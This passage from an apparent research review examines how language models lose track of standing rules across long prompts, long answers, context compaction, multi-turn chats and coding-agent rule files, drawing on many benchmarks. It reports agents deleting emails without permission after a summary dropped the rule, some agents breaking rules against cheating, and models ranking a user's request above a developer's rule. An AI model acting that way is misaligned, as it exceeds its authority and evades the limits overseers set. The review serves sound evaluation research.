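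Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters retrieve a fact from a long prompt. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around that sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When sentences of the same form replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more. This drop is less striking because, at 32,000 tokens, about 50 of the added sentences gave the river a different code and the prompt didn't indicate which one was right. In shorter prompts, where the added sentences were all about other things, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

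The share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in Liu's measure of error, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. These are correlations, since Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. The same process may make large models break rules, but this remains a conjecture.

Models also encode how far apart tokens are. In an earlier experiment, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the distances between tokens the same. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone does harm. When Liu repeated the experiment, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu's explanation is that such empty gaps never occur in training. Visible padding made of blank space, however, lowered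 the same model's score on multiple-choice exam questions from 59% to 36% at 4,096 tokens.

### Finding a fact and obeying a rule

Early research on long inputs mostly asked models to find a piece of information. According to Kutomanov, *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that accuracy was highest when the needed item was at the very beginning or end of the input, and noticeably lower in between. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the relevant passage, so that models had to connect the two by meaning. It tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

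Current models can find facts across longer distances. In July 2026, Eliav had five models answer questions about a fictional world described in 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed near perfect up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Close to their limits, models mostly failed by declining to answer, in up to 79% to 90% of cases. They never made up a fact.

A question indicates what the model should look for, but a standing rule has to be applied without a cue. The tenant's question about a deposit doesn't mention euros, yet the model must still follow the currency rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) makes a similar distinction between answering a query and following a rule that is always in force. Even tests of instructions in long contexts can miss this difference. *LIFBench* (2024) places its instruction at the end of the prompt,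 after the long text, so it measures how well a model carries out a fresh request on a long document.

The pattern from *Lost in the Middle* doesn't hold consistently for lists of rules either, and no single position is best for every model and list length. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between compliance and a rule's position in a list of ten. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude and Gemini models followed later rules more often than earlier ones. In IFScale, according to Kutomanov, models broke late rules more often than early ones, most noticeably with 150 to 200 rules in the prompt.

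The most encouraging result for long conversations comes from *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, December 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model twelve facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name or an instruction never to reveal a key. In each later turn, they added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text, then asked for a summary or an answer that depended on the twelve items. GPT-4o made no mistakes on these items through turn 142, when the researchers ran out of time, and DeepSeek made none in 200 turns. When a later message changed the project's name, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

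Simple items can therefore survive a lot of noise, at least when the model keeps repeating them. GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word in its summaries, so there was always a recent copy in the conversation. A rule could also count as kept because a summary mentioned it, even if no turn had given the model a reason to break it. At 600 words per turn, 200 turns come to roughly 160,000 tokens, and Ma and Liu only assumed that DeepSeek's context window could hold the conversation.

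The same study shows that a model can recall an instruction and still not follow it. When Ma and Liu asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek wrote 130. GPT-4o also gave five items when the prompt asked for at least eight. No other text separated these instructions from the answers, so distance can't explain the failures.

### The same rules with more text in between

Measuring how distance affects rule-following requires keeping the rules fixed and changing only the amount of other text. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, came close to this with 12 models in a scripted debugging session. At the second turn, the model read a file with three formatting requirements, such as starting every reply with "STATUS:", and five prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At some point between turn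 5 and turn 25, it had to write a long incident report, which a program checked against all eight rules. Some sessions also included descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens.

In the sessions with tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B also broke the ban more often as the session got longer, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Gemma is much smaller than the Nemotron and Qwen models, so size doesn't explain the difference, and Gamage could not identify the cause.

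Gamage ran a further control on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, replacing the cloud tool descriptions with slightly longer descriptions of neutral monitoring tools. The content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the harm they did. That harm was fairly small, at 13 and 7 percentage points. Gamage attributes the failures to diluted attention, but the experiment did not measure attention, and if longer text simply diluted attention more, the neutral descriptions should have done more harm.

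In Mittal's single prompts, models followed bans more reliably than a required closing phrase, the reverse of Gamage's result. This may be because each earlier reply that starts with "STATUS:" gives the model another example to copy, while a reply that obeys a ban doesn't visibly demonstrate the rule. Neither experiment tests this explanation. Gamage's final request also calls for a structured report, and models have a strong habit of using bullet points and headings in such reports, which makes the bans harder to follow.

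Neutral padding had little effect in another experiment. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts that contained many items. Each item was padded with seven repetitions of "The grass is green. There and back again.", marked as irrelevant. This more than doubled the length of the prompt, but success rates stayed broadly similar for the same number of items. However, such padding is easier to ignore than a long email thread.

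Much longer padding does harm some models. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that act through software tools) on ordinary tasks padded with irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano, which has an advertised window of one million tokens, declined gradually and was doing badly by 100,000. Grok 4 Fast, which has a window of two million, dropped abruptly between 50,000 and 100,000. Padding did more harm after the task than before it, which fits the idea that distance from the instruction matters. But the score covers the whole task, so a failure may come from poor reasoning or misused tools rather than a broken rule. Both models are also smaller, cheaper versions from 2025.

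None of these experiments tests a single program-checked rule on a current frontier model while adding only neutral text, up to several hundred thousand tokens. Real sessions also change topic and accumulate new rules as they get longer, so it is hard to attribute their failures to length. Kutomanov's review includes a recall experiment that held length fixed and varied the number of items to track. Models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. Kutomanov reports that model size predicted performance across models, but context window length did not.

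### Answers that run to thousands of words

A long answer moves the instructions further back even when the prompt is short, because everything the model writes is added to its context. The model also has to keep count of its sections to apply a rule about section 40. Its earlier sections may influence it more than the prompt does, so that it continues a pattern when the rules call for a change. This last effect is plausible, but the following tests don't isolate it.

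LongGenBench (2024) tested models on writing answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, with requirements tied to particular places in them. According to Kutomanov, models noticeably departed from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens, and increasingly so towards 16,000. At that length, Qwen2-72B met 24% of the requirements tied to a place. It wrote 94% of the required parts in the shorter task but 66% in the longer one, and around 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

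The problem persisted in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), which asked models for answers of up to 500 sections. Some of the models it tested were small, such as Qwen3-8B. Most models followed the rules for particular sections in answers of 5 to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had special requirements, and no model got more than 40 of those right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

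If the special requirements are spread evenly, this absolute decline means that the request for 500 sections changed the answer well before section 200, because a model that wrote normally up to that point would still have its correct sections from before it. The model may have skipped sections or stopped early. Unfinished answers also complicate the scores, because a missing section counts as a failure just like one that ignores its rule. The longer tasks also contain more special requirements, so they test the number of rules as well as the length.

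### When a summary replaces the rule

Compaction usually starts when a session has filled 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's setup, the model that does the work usually writes the summary too, and the new context contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Each later summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary usually stays lost unless the user repeats it or the model finds it in a file.

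Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether the missing rule causes the change in behavior. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, then did some other work and finally got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted once into a summary, models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Chen also edited the summary for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back. This is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations, but the uncompacted comparison for GLM-5.1 was only 5,900 tokens long, so it provides little evidence about much longer inputs.

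The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Chen also tested the same rules in different places, and compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user. In such software, the airline's system prompt would survive compaction, but a customer's request from the third turn might not.

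Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule and 28 of the 75 where it left the rule out.

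Estimates of how often rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues put a single rule at the start of each session of about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, and found that compaction methods kept 17% of the rules on average. Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules: no copying the original program, no internet access and no derivative work. The table converts their counts of lost rules into the share kept.

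| Test | Model or method | Rules kept in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, programming tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, programming tasks | GPT-5.4 | 41% |
| Salle and colleagues, programming tasks | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Claude Code | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | GPT-5.4-mini | 7% to 98%, depending on the type of session |
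| Wang and colleagues, rules from real GitHub issues | best method tested | 29% |

Some of the low scores reflect artificial sessions. Wang and colleagues built each chat session by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. But the methods also lost most rules in continuous research sessions. Session length had a clear, separate effect. Survival reached about 90% in agent sessions of 10,000 tokens and fell as the sessions grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each had to compress more material. Rules given later usually survived more often.

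Whether a summary keeps a rule also depends on the kind of rule. In the real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without knowing that a folder is off limits. In the programming tasks, the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but models still dropped them.

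Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In the programming tasks, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Part of this increase may come from differences between models, because the later averages include only runs with many compactions. The loss barely showed in task scores, because agents could reread their code and continue. Some agents broke the rules against cheating, but Salle and colleagues found that they began doing so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context.

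## Standing rules across long conversations

A model can break a standing rule even when no summary has removed it from the context. The airline's system prompt stays in the context for all forty turns, but so does everything the customer and the assistant write.

Researchers began to count these failures in 2024. Kutomanov's review describes two early tests, both scored by a program. Multi-IF extended IFEval prompts to three turns and added a rule at the second and third turns, while the earlier rules stayed in force. Scores fell with every turn for all 14 models, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns, and between questions they were given up to six rules about the form of their answers. The average per-rule score of three models fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth.

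In both tests the number of rules grew along with the number of turns, so the falling scores don't show how much of the decline was due to length. In MMMT-IF, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the per-rule score by 22.3 points on average, which hints at the effect of length. The models could evidently follow many of the rules they had been breaking once they no longer had to collect them from earlier turns.

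### Fifty turns with the same rule

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences by holding the number of rules fixed in some conversations and changing it in others. They used a model to extract the rules that people had given chatbots in a large collection of real chats from 2023. They then removed rules that fit few tasks, that models follow unasked, or that judge models disagreed on. This left 1,446 rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky."

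The researchers next invented 200 users, each with 50 questions that fit the person's job and daily routine. They ran each series of questions under seven schedules of rules, for a total of 1,400 conversations. The schedules follow five patterns, two of which run at two speeds. A judge model checked whether each reply met every rule in force at that turn. The table shows how many percentage points the share of successful replies fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

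| How the rules arrive | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at turn 1 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three rules at turn 1 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One rule at turn 1, a second at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| One rule, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The falls that Canaverde and colleagues report with a percent sign are differences between two scores, not relative declines. Nearly all are multiples of 0.5, as differences between shares of 200 conversations must be. The paper also gives an average of 63 for added rules, presumably because it includes the faster schedule, with a new rule every five turns.

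Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, though GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 4.5 points with a single rule. With three rules, Gemini ended below 60% whether it received them together or one after another.

Part of the large fall in accuracy for added rules comes from the longer list, because the comparison is between a reply under one rule and a reply under three. The order of arrival also matters, since average accuracy was lower as soon as the third rule was added than in conversations that started with three. If distance from the rules were the cause, accuracy should have been higher, because two of the three rules were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with new ones. A model may also treat the latest rule as a replacement, even though the user's message says that the earlier rules still apply.

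The conversations with replaced rules are the most informative about the effect of length. Each time a new rule replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to its turn-1 level, even at turn 41, when the context held roughly 24,000 tokens on average. This suggests that length alone did not make models break rules.

Replacing the older rules with a new one removes several possible causes of failure at once. The new rule appears right next to the question, the message includes an instruction to forget the older rules, and the model has not yet broken the new rule in an earlier reply that it might copy. The recovery therefore shows that length is not the only cause, but it does not show which of the other causes matters most.

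Longer conversations still seem to reduce accuracy indirectly. In the schedule that replaces the rule every ten turns, average accuracy was 22.7 points lower at turn 50 than at turn 1, even though the last rule was only nine turns old. Accuracy on a rule given at turn 1 took 49 turns to fall 26.1 points. Models thus follow late rules as well as early ones at first, but their accuracy then falls about five times as fast. One plausible reason is that a model at turn 42 has forty older replies in other styles to imitate, while a model at turn 2 has only one earlier reply, which usually follows the rule. SEQUOR doesn't test this explanation.

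Some conversations exceeded a model's context window, so the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule. This truncation can't explain the 27-point fall under random additions and replacements, because every rule in force in that condition had been given within the previous 15 turns.

The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-oss-120B, which is one of the 11 tested models. It correctly judged 93.55% of answers that other models had written to follow or violate a given rule. It recognized 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers, so it tends to be too strict, unlike GPT-4o in the study by Harada and colleagues. It may reject fewer compliant replies in the actual conversations. Gemma 3 4B lost 93.5 points when rules arrived every ten turns, so it must have scored at least 93.5 at turn 1. That would be hard if the judge rejected more than a tenth of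 compliant replies. But the judge may also miss more violations in the conversations, because accidental violations are probably harder to spot than deliberate ones.

Two design choices limit how far the results apply. Ten of the 11 models have openly available weights, and the other is a small, cheap version of Gemini, so SEQUOR does not show how the flagship models of 2026 perform. Canaverde and colleagues also removed every rule that models follow unasked, so a model that slips back into its usual style breaks the rules that remain. The same model would still satisfy an instruction to be polite, and real system prompts contain many such instructions.

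In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program-checked test with stronger models, pass rates did not detectably change with the number of turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The test gave 14 models 1,245 tasks, each a conversation of four to ten user turns with one to three rules that all had to hold in the final reply. But most models passed only about a third as often with three rules as with one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best all-rules score, at 48.4%.

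The two results are compatible, since ten turns is far fewer than fifty. The studies also differ in who writes the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, each model works with its own, including any that broke a rule. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 write every reply except the last, so the tested model has no rule-breaking replies of its own to copy. If models drift mainly by imitating themselves, this second design would hide most of the drift.

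### Conversations that last until the user gives up

SEQUOR's users keep asking questions no matter how often the model ignores them. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a test in which the simulated user leaves after three failed replies in a row. Until then, the user adds, changes and withdraws rules, switches topics and returns to old ones. A reply succeeds only if it meets every rule in force. Programs check nine of the 12 groups of rules, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three, which concern emotion, style and the age of the audience.

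Over 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and gave 14.1 fully correct replies. Its longest streak of correct replies averaged 8.8. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4 turns with 11.4 correct replies, and Llama 4 Maverick lasted 8.1 turns with 3.9 correct replies. Jia and colleagues also report a robustness score, which is the average share of correct replies per conversation. GPT-5 scored 66.4%. The score can't reach 100% because each conversation ends with three failures. A 20-turn conversation, for example, can score at most 85%.

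These figures make it possible to check whether a model's failures are independent from turn to turn. If a model fails each turn with probability *q*, regardless of what happened before, the average number of turns until three failures in a row is

$$\frac{1-q^{3}}{(1-q)\,q^{3}}$$

GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns. If those failures were independent, its conversations would last about 68 turns on average before ending with three failures in a row. They lasted less than a third of that, so the failures came in clusters. After a failed reply, GPT-5 succeeded on the next turn only 29% of the time, although the three failures that end every conversation lower this figure.

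Failures may cluster even if the model doesn't lose track of the conversation, because a difficult rule can stay in force for several turns and cause a failure each time, and some conversations are harder than others. EvolIF contains one very difficult group of rules, which requires a keyword to appear an exact number of times. GPT-5 met these rules 91% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 81%, but seven of the ten models stayed below 30%. The average for rules that ban words was 89%. As in Vasileva's single prompts, models fail at counting long before they fail at word choice. A weak model that receives a counting rule early may fail three times, after which the user leaves, so the endurance ranking partly measures how well models count.

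Jia and colleagues found the steepest losses of users around turns 4 and 11, which they interpret as limits on how much complexity models can track. The loss around turn 4 also has a simpler explanation, since no user can leave before the third turn. The rules, topics and number of requirements also change during the conversation, so EvolIF measures how well models handle changing demands and can't isolate how adherence to a single rule fades.

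### One request in several messages

People often give their requirements bit by bit, because they only notice what they need after seeing a first answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this. The researchers took tasks with a complete instruction, such as writing a database query or solving a word problem, and cut each instruction into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, the newest from the first half of 2025.

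Scores fell for every model on every task, by an average of 39% in relative terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered 97.3% of the database tasks correctly when it got the whole instruction at once, and 43.8% when it got the pieces one at a time. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. When one message listed all the pieces, Gemini scored 94.9%, and models on average kept 95% of their original performance.

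Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model. Scores on a model's good runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The researchers attribute this to models answering too early. A model guesses at the missing requirements, writes a full solution, and then keeps its guesses when the real requirements arrive. Two messages were enough to cause the problem, and in most tasks the exchange stayed under 8,000 tokens, so long conversations and crowded contexts don't explain it.

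Laban and colleagues' result is relevant to rules added later in a conversation, although they did not test standing rules. When a user adds a length limit in the third message, the model has to rebuild an answer it has already written, and the old answer stays in the context as a pattern to continue. This could also be why models followed added rules so poorly in SEQUOR. In Laban and colleagues' tests, repeating every earlier requirement at each turn improved results by 15% to 20%, but models still did better when they got the whole task in a single message. A system prompt warning that the user would probably reveal the task over several messages raised scores by about 1%.

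The problem has since shrunk a little. Laban and his team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average decline of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that small models can avoid most of the loss after training on the answers they themselves give when they have the complete instructions, which suggests that model size is not the main obstacle.

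### When the rule comes from the developer

In SEQUOR the user both gives the rules and asks the questions. The airline's rules come from its developers, and the customer never sees them. Developers rely on the system prompt overriding a user's messages when the two conflict, because developers are responsible for the product and anyone can type into the chat window. The user decides within the limits the developers set. If a user's own instructions conflict, the latest one normally applies.

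Putting a rule in the system prompt doesn't enforce this order. The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show who wrote each part. It has to learn in training that text after one marker takes priority over text after another.

A system-prompt rule can therefore fail in two ways. Suppose the airline's assistant breaks its rule by promising a refund at turn 30. If the customer had only asked about the weather in Lisbon, nobody wanted the rule broken, so its influence on the model has faded. If the customer had demanded the promise, the model has put the customer's wish above the developers' rule. A reminder may be enough to fix the first failure, but in the second the model may have taken full account of the rule and still wrongly given the customer priority. Ordinary requests can also create a mild, unintended conflict, for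 example when a user asks for a comparison table and the system prompt requires plain text.

Two tests from 2025 each cover one side of this distinction. According to Xu and colleagues, SysBench tests whether models keep following a system prompt from turn to turn. IHEval tests whether models give the system prompt priority when the user's instructions conflict with it.

In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues also put one formatting rule in the system prompt and a conflicting one in the user's message, then checked which one the response followed. For example, one rule required the whole response to be in English and the other required it to be in French. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives another example from the test, in which the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than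 five. The models did not reliably prioritize the system prompt, even in conflicts this simple.

Such pairs are easy to score, but they make the developer's intention harder to recognize than usual. A bare request for ten sentences could be a default that users may change, and a sensible person might well write the short blog post. The intention behind a ban on promising refunds is clearer. *Control Illusion* also dates from February 2025, so it shows how older models behaved. Models can also favor a rule for its content alone, as they did with Vasileva's contradictory prompts, where both rules had the same author. A test of priority has to swap the two rules between the developer and the user to separate the effect of authority from that of content.

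*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent models on system prompts. Human experts wrote 1,645 tasks and a checklist for each. Some tasks are a single complex request, some depend on instructions from earlier in the conversation, and some have a system prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the last reply, which passed only if it satisfied the whole checklist. The table gives all-rules scores for models that reasoned before answering.

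| Kind of task | Average number of criteria | Average number of turns | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex request | 7.4 | 1 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| System prompt | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 had the highest average in the test, 77.9%, but that figure includes the single requests. It scored about 74% and 73% on the two kinds of task that involve a conversation.

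All three models scored lowest on system prompts, but those tasks also have the longest checklists. Taking roots, as for the earlier ten-rule scores, gives GPT-5 a success rate per criterion of about 98% for single requests, 95% for instructions from earlier turns and 97% for system prompts. These figures are rough because they assume that the criteria are equally difficult and fail independently. They suggest that GPT-5 follows a developer's rule at least as reliably as a user's earlier instruction, and that longer checklists lower the score for system prompts.

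The experts kept only tasks that a model had failed, so these scores are for difficult cases and would be higher for everyday requests. He and colleagues also give one score for all system-prompt tasks, so readers can't tell whether a model gradually stopped following a rule or broke it to follow the user's request.

ComplexIF tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest flagship models in any of these tests. Besides its program-checked tasks, ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with checklists, which Xu and colleagues developed from the AdvancedIF prompts. A system prompt sets the rules in 529 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the checklist tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the program-checked ones. However, Claude had an advantage on the checklist tasks because it wrote them, the researchers kept only those it could solve within eight attempts, and it was one of the three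 judges.

### Programs, judges and simulated users

Models break more rules when more rules apply in the same conversation. Multi-IF, MMMT-IF and ComplexIF show this with program checks, and SEQUOR shows it with a judge model.

There is less evidence that models follow a single rule less reliably as a conversation goes on. It comes mainly from SEQUOR, where the judge saw only one rule and one reply at a time, so the number of turns could not directly influence its verdict. Gamage's program-checked sessions partly support the finding, but the decline there affected bans rather than required items. SEQUOR's rules include both bans and requirements, so its average may hide a similar difference.

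Absolute scores from different judges are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses, and switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected how the models ranked. A drop in score between two turns under the same judge is therefore better evidence than the score at either turn.

SEQUOR's simulated users also behave differently from real ones. Canaverde and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions not to make any depend on an earlier answer. The simulated users never react to a broken rule, whereas a real customer might complain and so remind the tested model of it. Real users also combine rules and questions that belong together, while SEQUOR may attach a demand for rap-battle style to a question about someone's work.

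Real conversations are also harder because people change their minds, misunderstand terms or give up in frustration. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' study reveals something new at each turn and has supplied everything by the end, so they believe that their results understate the problem. Their scoring was generous too, since it credited a model with its best attempt at any turn. They concede, though, that giving one small piece of information per message is an unnatural way to ask for something.

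The model that plays the user can also affect the result. In EvolIF, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a robustness score of 47.9% when its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the user's messages, and 38.1% when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them. The two groups contained different conversations and personalities, so wording may explain only part of the gap. The ranking of the ten models stayed similar whichever model wrote the messages.

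## Rules given to working agents: tests and incidents

Unlike the airline's assistant, which can only write replies, an agent can also edit files, run commands, send messages and delete data, often for dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work. Its rules therefore cover actions as well as text, and they come from other places besides the system prompt and the conversation.

### What a coding agent receives

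When a programmer types "fix the login page" into a coding agent, most of the text the model reads comes from the project's files and from the coding tool, the program that connects the model to files and commands. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the full exchange between models and coding tools in 217 programming tasks and sorted the rules given to the models by source.

| Source | Typical content | Share of tasks | Visible to the user |
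|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Language, format, forbidden actions | 100% | Wholly or partly |
| User's request | The job and its requirements | 100% | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Which tools exist and what input they accept | 91% | No |
| Automatic reminders | Notes that the coding tool inserts during the session | 73% | No |
| Repository rule file | Naming, formatting and other project conventions | 54% | Yes |
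| Skill file | The steps for a particular kind of job | 22% | Yes |
| Memory file | Progress and preferences from earlier work | 15% | Wholly or partly |

A repository rule file is a plain text file stored with a project's code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, while the competing tools Kilo and Droid use AGENTS.md. The file doesn't confirm that the agent has followed it, so the owner may not notice a broken rule for weeks.

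Together these sources produce long lists of rules. The average OctoBench task has 33 yes-or-no checks. If failures were independent, a model would need to pass each check about 98% of the time to have an even chance of passing all 33.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 43% of the constraints in real applications apply only under certain conditions. For example, an answer may have to include a keyword only if the answer is longer than 100 words. An agent has to notice when such a condition is met, which may be halfway through a job. About a quarter of the instructions in *AGENTIF* contain rules about other rules, such as which of two requirements takes priority.

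### Real system prompts, one response at a time

AGENTIF uses the system prompts of 50 agents. Qi and colleagues found 40 of them on GitHub, including those of the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and took the other ten from industrial workflows. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them. The 707 resulting instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Code checks some constraints, GPT-4o judges others, and for some GPT-4o finds the relevant passage and code checks it. The models write only one response to each instruction, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent follows its rules throughout a whole job.

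Of the 15 models tested, QwQ-32B had the best all-rules score (27.2%) and o1-mini had the best per-rule score (59.8%). GPT-4o scored 58.5% per rule, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. The newest model dates from April 2025, so these scores are for an earlier generation of models.

Compliance varied widely with the form of the rule. O1-mini followed 59.8% of the rules stated plainly, 37.5% of the conditional ones and 80.8% of those shown only through examples. All 15 models did best on rules shown only through examples.

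Qi and colleagues tested why conditional rules fail by removing the condition from rules that a model had broken. In more than 30% of cases the model then complied, and they count the original violations in these cases as failures to recognize that the condition held. The true share may be lower, because any change in wording can turn a failure into a success and an unconditional rule is more prominent. In the remaining cases the model still broke the rule, so the condition was not the main problem.

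Most errors with tool rules were in choosing which tools to use. Models called tools that the prompt prohibited or skipped tools that it required. Wrong tool names and invalid inputs were less common.

Failures tended to occur together, as in GPT-4's results on FollowBench. If o1-mini's failures had been independent, it would have followed every rule in about 0.2% of responses. It did so in 26.9%, and the remaining responses broke roughly half of their rules. One likely cause is that a response in the wrong form, such as prose where the prompt requires a tool call, fails every check on that call.

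When instructions exceeded 6,000 words, models almost never followed every rule. Qi and colleagues advise developers to split such prompts into smaller tasks. Longer prompts probably also contain more rules and tools, so the result doesn't show that length itself caused the failures.

Despite its name, *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) is a separate test and doesn't update these figures. It scored four commercial agents as they were in December 2025, including Genspark at 0.635 and ChatGPT's agent at 0.626. Those scores reflect factual accuracy and logic as well as instruction-following.

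### Keeping to limits while using tools

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models over whole sequences of actions. Each of its 200 tasks contains one or more questions that the model answers by calling tools, subject to an average of seven types of rule. Some rules limit the number of tool calls or rounds. Others fix the order of actions, such as getting authorization before opening certain data, or set the length, format and content of the final answer. The researchers wrote the rules to fit a solution that a model had already found, and computer science students checked the tasks for contradictions.

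After every step, a program checks the model's output against the rules. It runs a tool call only if the call complies. Otherwise it sends the model an explanation of the breach and a prompt to correct it. Ye and colleagues therefore report two scores, one that allows breaches if they are corrected and one that allows no breaches. The table shows six of the nine models, all with reasoning switched on.

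| Model | Solved, corrected breaches allowed | Solved with no breach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 8.2% |

No model reached 20% under the strict rule. Small differences between closely ranked models mean little, since GPT-5.1's strict score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three runs.

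These percentages count only tasks in which the model also answered every question correctly, so they understate how often models follow the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, broke a rule in up to 86.8% of tasks, which leaves about 13% without a breach. It solved 9.0% of tasks perfectly with reasoning and 6.5% without, so it got the right answers in roughly half to two thirds of the runs in which it broke no rule. Breaches were the larger obstacle, although a model that is struggling with a hard task may also break more rules as a result. All nine models broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks.

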